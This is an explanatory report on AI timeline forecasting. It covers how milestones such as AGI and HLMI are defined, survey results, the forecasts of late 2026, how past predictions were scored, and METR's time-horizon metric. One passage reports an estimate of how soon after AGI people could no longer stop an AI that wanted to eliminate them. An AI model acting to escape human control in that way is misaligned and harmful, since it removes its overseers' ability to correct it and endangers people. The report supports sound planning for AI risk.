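# Uncertainty about the speed of AI development and why it makes risk hard to plan for

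## What is being forecast, and how far the forecasts differ

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, usually the ability to do most intellectual work about as well as people. Informed forecasters disagree about the date by decades. Some expect the decisive steps in 2027, while others put the middle of their range around 2050 and allow that it may not happen this century. The disagreement matters because laws, institutions and technical safeguards take years to build, and the people building them do not know how many years they have.

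Pamlin and Armstrong (2015), in *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, a report for the Global Challenges Foundation, called AI one of the least understood of the dangers they covered, which ranged from nuclear war to asteroid strikes. They said powerful AI could come much sooner or much later than expected. They also criticised public studies of climate change for focusing on the most likely scenarios and mostly leaving extreme warming out of their tables, and they asked for decisions based on "the whole probability distribution". This advice applies even more to AI, because forecasters have nothing like the physics behind a climate model.

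Since 2015, forecasts across the whole range have moved closer to the present, though the "short" and "long" timeline camps still disagree. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord passes on the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that before ChatGPT a "short" timeline meant something like ten to twenty years, and that many people known for "long" timelines now give about the same figure.

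### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most common term and the most loosely defined. Broadly, it means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, but forecasters who put a date on it tend to use their own definitions. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, counts a system as AGI once it is intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, set a stricter standard in its June 2026 report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It required AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI could meet Alexander's definition years before it met the institute's, because falling short in a single occupation would be enough to fail the stricter test.

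The term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) comes from surveys of AI researchers and means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Every task" includes physical work such as plumbing and surgery, so HLMI, taken literally, requires capable robots, while AGI may not.

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Ord's working definition for planners is AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose that point because plans that produce results after it will probably be heavily disrupted, however good they are.

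The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, divides AI progress into narrower milestones. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), an automated coder exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A superhuman AI researcher exists roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Headlines often present a forecast for one of these as a forecast for "AGI", although the milestones could be years apart.

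Sharper definitions help only to a point. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. It is a good landmark for hikers planning their route from the valley, but once they are in the mist, they cannot say exactly when they entered it. In February 2026, *Nature* published a piece arguing that existing systems already qualify as AGI. Ord uses a somewhat higher standard but grants that the matter is debatable. People looking at the same systems can therefore disagree about whether a forecast has come true.

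Strictly speaking, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated level. Someone who gives a median of 2034 thinks AI is as likely as not to reach that level by the end of 2034. The median alone doesn't show how much probability that person puts on next year, or on 2060.

### Arrival, improvement and adoption

"Fast AI progress" can mean that a capability arrives soon, that AI improves quickly once it has arrived, or that society quickly puts it to use. People often conflate these, but Scott Alexander estimates each one separately on Astral Codex Ten.

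Alexander's "diffusion gap" is the time between the arrival of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and the point when AI actually does half of such jobs. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. He compares AI with the personal computer, which took about twenty years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being present in most jobs. AI has so far spread faster than the PC did at the same stage, and an AI good enough to do office work could also handle much of its own installation, including security, specialist software and staff training. Regulation could slow adoption, and it accounts for almost all the probability Alexander gives to a gap of more than ten years, though he notes that regulators delayed even Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, by only about five years.

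The "superhuman gap" has the same starting point and ends with AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gives a 25% chance that this gap lasts less than one year, 50% that it lasts less than four, and 75% that it lasts less than ten. Chess and Go programs took only a few years to go from beating some professionals to beating everybody, which suggests a short gap. The gap could be longer because training data is scarcer above the human level, and a system that outclasses experts in one kind of contest may still be very bad at other things that genius requires.

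Alexander's median for the superhuman gap is shorter than his median for the diffusion gap, so in most of his scenarios superhuman AI exists before human-level AI has finished spreading through the economy. Little change in an ordinary office would therefore not show that AI has stalled, and a startling laboratory result would not show that mass redundancies will follow within the year.

Which speed matters depends on the danger. Large-scale unemployment requires widespread adoption, while a very capable system could be stolen or misused as soon as it exists. Loss of human control might depend on both capability and adoption, and Alexander estimates its timing separately. He gives a 25% chance that fewer than three years pass between AGI and the point at which people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them, a 50% chance that fewer than ten pass, and a 75% chance that fewer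 than fifty do. He calls these figures a hand-wave. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* lists other things people may mean by timelines, including the time until AI has taken over AI research and the time until it visibly affects the physical world. Forecasters who agree about all of these events could still give very different dates if each is forecasting a different one.

### The effect of wording

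The best evidence that forecasts depend on how the milestone is defined comes from a late 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the responses of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. AI Impacts asked some of them when HLMI would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others when every occupation would become fully automatable, meaning that machines could do the whole job better and more cheaply than people. It told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption.

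| Question, 2023 survey | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task (HLMI) | 2027 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

The two medians are 69 years apart, and it is hard to see how both could be right. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The way the questions were asked may explain part of the gap. Respondents in the occupations group first estimated dates for several particular jobs, from truck driver to surgeon, and named one they expected to be among the last automated, which brings the hard cases to mind. They may also have considered obstacles to adoption, such as licensing boards and customers who prefer a human, despite instructions to leave adoption out. A journalist could accurately report either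 2047 or 2116 from this survey as the view of AI researchers.

In the 2022 survey, the corresponding medians were 2060 and 2164. A year of unusually visible progress, including the release of ChatGPT, brought the median HLMI date forward by 13 years. The gap between the two questions' medians in the later survey was about five times as large. Individual answers vary wildly, and even the combined forecasts, as Forethought describes them, have 80% intervals that stretch from years to centuries. All the forecasts assume that scientific work continues without major disruption.

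### The forecasts at the end of 2026

Several prominent forecasts changed sharply in November 2026. On 5 November METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published an assessment of the pace of research inside the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, but said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise it. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

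Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that every forecaster in the AI Futures Project now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland and colleagues took METR's report to imply that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had used a model that put the chance of such a large speed-up by then below 4%. As recently as August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported that the forecasters' timelines were only slightly shorter.

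Eli Lifland's forecasts shifted by years in both directions within sixteen months. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* gives his median for top-expert-level AI as 2033 in July 2025 and 2035 by November of that year. Then, with METR's report, he moved his median for the narrower superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Lifland is a careful forecaster who works on little else, so these shifts suggest reading any single median with a margin of several years.

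Other observers did not fully agree with the group. Mowshowitz thinks the direction is right but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, rejects even the direction. He uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI to argue that the systems manage far shorter stretches of real work than the influential forecasts assume, and that the gap is widening.

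Later in the month the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who has long expected later dates. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil traces most of their disagreement to the likelihood of a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems get better at AI research, use a fixed stock of computing power far more efficiently, and so produce still better AI systems, for many rounds before the process fizzles out. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Neither treats that difference as enormous, and they agree that even at Erdil's figure the world needs a plan it does not have.

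Kokotajlo and Erdil were further apart in 2023, when *AI Timelines* (Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil, 2023) compared its three authors' median forecasts for when AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Ajeya Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040.

Patel himself expects superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* defines superintelligence as AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' predictions, runs two long-standing questions with formal tests attached. The Metaculus figures below date from July 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned its panel in April and May.

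| Forecaster | What has to exist | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | As above |
| Kokotajlo, in Patel, November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 | No substantial slowdown of the AI companies |
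| Erdil, in Patel, November 2026 | The same | 10–20% within three years | None stated |
| Erdil, in Patel, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | None stated |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | None stated |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: one system that passes tests including a Turing test, a mathematics exam and an old video game | August 2028 | None |
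| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI: harder tests, including the assembly of a model car | October 2032 | None |
| Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | None stated |
| Ord, in Forethought, 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away | None stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | AGI arrives before 2100 |

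Some of this spread comes from differences in what is being forecast. A superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027, long before a machine that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every desk-based occupation. But definitions do not explain all of the spread, since Kokotajlo and Erdil gave different forecasts in answer to the same question.

The conditions attached to these forecasts matter as much as the dates. The institute's experts gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100, and their median of 2050 assumes that it does. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore half of 80%, or roughly 40%, so their unconditional median is later than the 2050 figure that people quote. The forecast for 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Lifland and colleagues use the same post to call for a pause or a substantial slowing of frontier development. If governments and companies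 took that advice, the superhuman researcher would not arrive on schedule, but that would not make the forecast wrong.

The rows are also not independent. Alexander says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project and sides with Lifland's later numbers over Kokotajlo's, and those numbers have since changed. Agreement between his row and the project's is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The figures from Metaculus, Ord and the institute also predate METR's November assessment.

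### What a single year leaves out

The calculations in this report use Alexander's distribution, referred to here as the example timeline. It gives a 25% chance of AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2034 and 75% by the end of 2045, and the probability rises at a constant rate between these dates. It is convenient because it is clearly defined and gives real weight to both early and late dates. It isn't necessarily more accurate than other forecasts, and Alexander keeps part of the last 25% for the possibility that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

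On the example timeline, the chance that AGI arrives in 2034 is under 4%, although most people would shorten this forecast to "AGI in 2034". If a government prepared for AGI to arrive within two years of 2034, there would be about a 15% chance of it arriving in that window, a 39% chance of it arriving earlier and a 45% chance of it arriving later.

Ord makes the same complaint about real forecasts. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's distribution for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028, with a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord says almost anyone told "four years" would hear something like three to five and plan accordingly. The same distribution gave a 28% chance that such AI would arrive in the then-current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. A planner who acted on the most likely term would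 have a 65% chance of being wrong, with no fallback if the AI arrived earlier and no way to benefit if it arrived later.

Part of the public disagreement over timelines comes from reducing a wide range of possible dates to a single date or short period. One person says that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another replies that ten or twenty is more likely. Ord points out that both statements are true on his own distribution. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) had the same problem, and many readers took its title for a prediction. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

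A median can also move when the only new evidence is that AGI has not arrived yet. Suppose that 2027 ends without AGI and no other evidence comes in. The example timeline loses its first 25 percentage points, and the median of the remaining probability falls in the middle of 2040. A reader who remembered only the original median of 2034 would see it slip by about six years in eighteen months, and might well conclude that the forecasters had backed away from their earlier view, when they had only ruled out the years that had passed.

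## What past forecasts got wrong

Until AGI exists, the only forecasts of its arrival that can be proven wrong are those that were too early. A 1970 forecast that AGI would arrive by 1990 has already failed. A forecast made today for 2090 may be sixty years too late, but nobody can show that yet. All the failed forecasts would therefore be too early even if most forecasters' dates were much too late. To learn which way forecasters tend to err, researchers have to score their predictions about smaller things that can already be checked, such as exam results, games and company revenue. In recent years, many of those predictions, though not all, have underestimated the speed of progress.

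### Predicted dates for human-level AI

The best-known study of old AI predictions is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had searched the literature back to 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. If a forecaster had named a year with a 50% chance, he used that year, and for a range he used the midpoint. He did not adjust dates for partial or superintelligent AI, so the list mixes milestones that could be years apart.

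The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. Many predictions still clustered, with 21 of the 62 classed as expert and 13 of the other 33 putting AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had no visible advantage over anyone else. One common explanation for the cluster is that a date about twenty years away makes a forecaster's work sound relevant but can't be proved wrong before the forecaster's career ends. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for a rival theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

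Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and others rested on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public data had no column for whether the forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person reached a date, in which "expert authority" meant roughly an expert's unexplained intuition or a layman relying on experts. An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert. Some forecasters, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, were counted in both groups. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post of the same title and noted that Grace had found the error because the data were public.

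Armstrong then redid the analysis with people grouped by field. Among researchers working on AGI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everybody else. So the groups do differ, and the people most committed to AGI expected it soonest. The clustering still appears, but it is weaker and rests on data Armstrong called incredibly sparse.

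A cluster of forecasts at twenty years is also poor evidence of bias, because honest forecasters who have learned nothing new about the date could produce the same pattern as self-serving ones. Suppose someone thinks that AGI, if it has not yet arrived, has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year. Without making any mistake in reasoning, that person will always give a median twenty years away, whether asked in 1980 or 2010.

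The sample leans towards early dates. AI Impacts (2015) gives the example of a bet between Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The compilers recorded Kurzweil's "yes" as a prediction but left out Kapor's "no". The sample is also small compared with the number of public predictions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count of around 1,300 predictions of human-level AI, of varying quality, made by 2018.

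### Whether AI was over-promised again and again

Muehlhauser (2016) found one period of serious over-promising about human-level AI, from 1956 to about 1973. He read histories of the field and tracked down the original statements for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. He was examining an argument sceptics often make, that AI researchers have promised human-level machines in every generation and so today's forecasts are probably too early as well. After that period, few experts discussed human-level AI even as a medium-term possibility, partly because they remembered the earlier failure. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", commercial programs for narrow jobs such as configuring computer orders.

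Some early forecasts were too optimistic. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosive advance in science in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. But critics have exaggerated several famous misses. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article has enough plain errors, including the name "Ronald Turing", to make his denial believable. Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs that involve rough physical surroundings or face-to-face service.

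Remembered public statements make the field look more optimistic than it was. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. The first two periods have passed, so well over half of the respondents were too early by most definitions of the milestone, but the most common answer was still the longest one. By contrast, all six predictions from before 1980 in the corrected Armstrong and Sotala data put AI less than 30 years away, according to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*.

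The failure of early promises about AGI shows that capable people can be wrong by decades. It is weak evidence of how the present boom will end, because it is a single case and the people who made those promises had no systems anywhere near as capable as today's.

### The 2016 survey milestones

Surveys avoid some of these problems because everyone answers the same question. In 2016 Katja Grace and her collaborators asked AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the answers and noted that the researchers expected many of the milestones within a decade, which would let people judge how reliable the experts were.

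In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander scored forecasts from 352 experts several years after they made them. He took the year when the experts put the chance at 50% as their forecast, and found that they were too early six times and too late six times. The only result outside their 90% range was that AI still could not beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds. The experts had predicted that AI would be able to write a high-school history essay in 2023, which is also when Alexander judged that it could.

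Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022 with the same wording and mostly new respondents, and this time the experts did badly. Nine milestones came sooner than the median forecast and none came later. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed, reached five of the nine, which the experts had expected to take four to ten years. The experts also predicted that an AI good enough to win the World Series of Poker would arrive in 2027, although a program called Pluribus had arguably reached that level in 2019.

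The nine-to-nil score exaggerates the experts' tendency to predict milestones too late. The earliest median date in the 2022 answers was 2024, so there had been almost no time for a milestone to be late when Alexander scored them. Better evidence of the tendency is that eight of the nine milestones arrived outside the experts' 90% range. The experts were also poor at judging which tasks AI would master first, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between their order and the real one.

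Alexander suspects that many respondents give a number of years that sounds reasonable, regardless of when they are asked. Their predicted dates would have moved by six years between 2016 and 2022 if they had always given the same number, and not at all if they had believed in fixed dates; the median shift was three years. If Alexander is right, the 2016 group was partly lucky, because its habitual "five to ten years" happened to end when language models became useful.

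The score also depends on what counts as an achievement. In his first table, Alexander lists transcribing accented speech and building a 3D scene from a video as things AI had learned to do well ahead of the 2016 forecasts. In his second table, he lists both as still unachieved. Counting them as unachieved would turn two of the six expert forecasts that seemed too slow into open questions.

### The mathematics gold medal

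The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, also held in 2022, allows a cleaner comparison of different kinds of forecaster. Its 169 participants included experts in particular risks and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Participants forecast when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%.

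Both groups also underestimated progress on three tests of language models, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. These errors are hardly independent, because a forecaster who didn't anticipate the rapid progress in language models would have been wrong on all four questions.

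The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Across the 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the existing trend.

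*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier series of contests with similar results, in which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmark progress between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low.

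### Eighteen months of faster progress

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, scored several groups' forecasts of AI progress over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI researchers had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic, and things they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen.

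Mathematics produced the largest errors. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of more than 1,000 expected AI to solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, although formal validation could take years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. His forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was also too low, but his forecast for METR's time horizon, which the next section covers, was close. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment yet.

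Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old one and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Steady progress can double a score from 2% to 4% and later from 10% to 20%, but he had expected the second step to be more like 10% to 12%.

Forecasts for 2025 erred differently. Ajeya Cotra recorded hers in a survey in December 2024 and later scored them on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had somewhat overestimated progress on benchmarks and greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that others who took the survey also overestimated progress on benchmarks. They forecast a score of 88% by the end of the year on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The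 actual score was 81%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026).

| Forecaster | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Error | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% chance of the actual result | July 2025 | Too slow | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Todd, August 2025 | FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow | Todd |
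| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic revenue, end of 2026 | $90bn a year | $100bn a year by July 2026 | Too slow | Todd |
| *AI 2027* | Largest AI company's revenue, September 2026 | $38bn a year | About $65bn a year | Too slow | Todd |
| *AI 2027* | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too fast | AI Futures Project |
| Most forecasters | Effect on GDP and jobs | Small | Small | About right | Todd |

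Todd's results are partly provisional because several of the forecasts he scored were for the end of 2026, which had not arrived when he wrote. A forecast that was too low counts as a miss as soon as AI passes it, but one that may be too high stays open until the deadline. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 was still open, and he thinks it may prove too high.

A verdict on company leaders' forecasts depends on whose claims are included. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* rates this mostly false but says the uneven abilities of current systems make it hard to judge. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that about a 6% chance under a precise definition.

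### The grading of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, has AI go from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its authors have since graded it twice. In February 2026 they estimated that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the scenario's speed, and they used this figure to adjust its dates. The first 21 months, up to the start of 2027, would take about 32 months and last until the end of 2027, and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. When they also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the period from automated coding to superintelligence moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

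The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. It is an average within categories, such as revenue and computing power, and then across them. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, because seven of them concern computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to 70–90%. They had dropped some old predictions by then, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so faster progress does not explain the whole increase. AI would automate coding in mid-2027 at 75% of the predicted pace, and in early 2028 at 60%.

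The grading is weakest on "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up the people building it. The AI Futures Project had set it too high at the start of its story, because METR had not yet published a trial in which early-2025 tools slowed experienced programmers down. In a reply to a reader, the project said it really wished it had better estimates. Uplift matters more to the forecast than revenue does, since the story depends on AI accelerating its own development.

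Some parts of the scenario cannot be averaged. Lifland and colleagues judged the section on coding in early 2026 "very on-point". They thought the mid-2026 section was more of a miss, because China's government does not seem to have merged its AI projects as it does in the scenario.

Events that move slower than the scenario are not necessarily moving slower than its authors expected. Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's pace was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than the December 2028 that their model gave, because he had added time for undiscovered mistakes in the model. In August 2026 he thought this had been a good decision, but by November his forecasts had moved sharply earlier.

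### How forecasts swung in 2025 and 2026

Opinion beyond the AI Futures Project changed just as abruptly. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls that in October 2025 the well-known programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they would need another decade. Two months later, after trying newer coding agents, Karpathy said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin had been preparing a video on why experts' timelines had grown longer, but the mood had reversed by the time he published it.

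The technology had changed less than people's attitudes towards it. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks, progress sped up in September 2024 and then continued at the faster rate. Wiblin found no progress on the obstacles that sceptics had named in 2025, such as AI's inability to keep learning on the job. AI agents had become reliable enough to finish long tasks, and many people noticed this at the same time.

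The AI Futures forecasters also lengthened their timelines over 2025, then shortened them in the first quarter of 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that he had moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount. Earlier revisions were much larger. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* puts Kokotajlo's 2018 median for AGI at 2070.

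When forecasters all revise their forecasts in the same direction, they may be responding to the same good evidence or repeating the same mistake. Kokotajlo partly defers to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, when he estimates how quickly uplift is growing. In August 2026 he was encouraged that three methods of estimating when automated coding will arrive gave nearly the same answer. But the forecasters chose the inputs to all three, and the team acknowledged that it might have leaned towards its existing views without noticing. The agreement would be stronger evidence if people who had not seen each other's estimates had supplied the inputs.

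Readers also remember forecasts selectively. Kokotajlo became well known for a 2021 blog post forecasting the years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* jokes that he got everything right, then lists the exceptions. He predicted that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. He also expected more AI propaganda than there turned out to be. AI forecasting could look hopeless to someone who collected only Musk's failures, or uncannily accurate to someone who collected only Kokotajlo's successes.

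### Whether AGI is nearer than forecasters say

AI has recently progressed faster than forecasters predicted. How strongly this suggests that AGI will also arrive earlier than forecast depends on how closely the things they got wrong are connected to AGI.

The example timeline gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2034. Suppose that progress as fast as that of the past 18 months was twice as likely in worlds where AGI arrives by then as in worlds where it arrives later. The chance of AGI by 2034 rises to 67%, and the median moves earlier, to mid-2031. If the fast progress was only 1.2 times as likely, the chance rises to about 55% and the median moves by little more than a year. Nobody has measured this ratio, and people can disagree about it even when they accept the same benchmark results. Epoch AI points out that some people have long timelines because they think benchmarks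 are weak evidence of progress towards HLMI, so a surprising score gives them little reason to change their dates.

Forecasters who underestimated AI in mathematics were right that employment and GDP would barely change, which supports some of their caution. Alexander's definition of AGI refers to knowledge-work jobs, and solving contest problems with checkable answers is only a small part of those jobs. Revenue is better evidence than a test score because customers pay for work they find useful, and most forecasters underestimated revenue too.

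Success at short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones either. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger from AI to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring their views closer together. The participants expected one of the best questions they found to close only about 5% of the gap. They disagreed about catastrophe rather than AGI dates, but the result suggests that a few more years of forecasting scores may settle little. One of the things most likely to change each group's mind was hearing that its own peers had changed theirs.

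The case for an earlier date is strongest against forecasters who predicted a late AGI date because they expected slow progress, and who have not revised that date since. Todd says he had corrected his two main mistakes by the end of 2025. The AI Futures forecasters publish revisions every few months, and the example timeline dates from June 2026, after most of the surprises in this section. Making those forecasts earlier because of what happened in 2025 would count the same evidence twice.

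## What measured trends can and cannot say

The most closely watched trend in AI is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It has grown exponentially since 2019, and forecasters extrapolate it to estimate when AI will be able to do months or years of work. But people who accept all of METR's data still disagree about what it implies for ordinary jobs.

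### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by timing people, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or an estimate if METR has no reliable human time. AI systems then attempt each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.

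AI systems usually succeed less often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to the results. METR (2026) set out the formula in a March post on modelling choices. Slightly rearranged, the chance p that a system completes a task of length t is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR fits h and β separately to each system's results. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β controls how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p equals 0.8, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

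These two horizons can be far apart. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Those values imply a shallow curve, with a β of about 0.6. On that curve, the model has about a 40% chance of completing a task that takes a person 24 hours, but it fails almost one in five tasks that take a person an hour.

A 12-hour horizon means that an AI can replace 12 hours of human work. People often take it to mean that the AI can work unattended for 12 hours, but AI systems usually finish several times faster than people do. The work must also form a single connected task. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks, because many workers could divide them up.

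A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and the odds on any one task can be very different. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Wiblin points out that giving the AI more attempts helps only with the tasks it sometimes completes.

### From 16 hours to a working year

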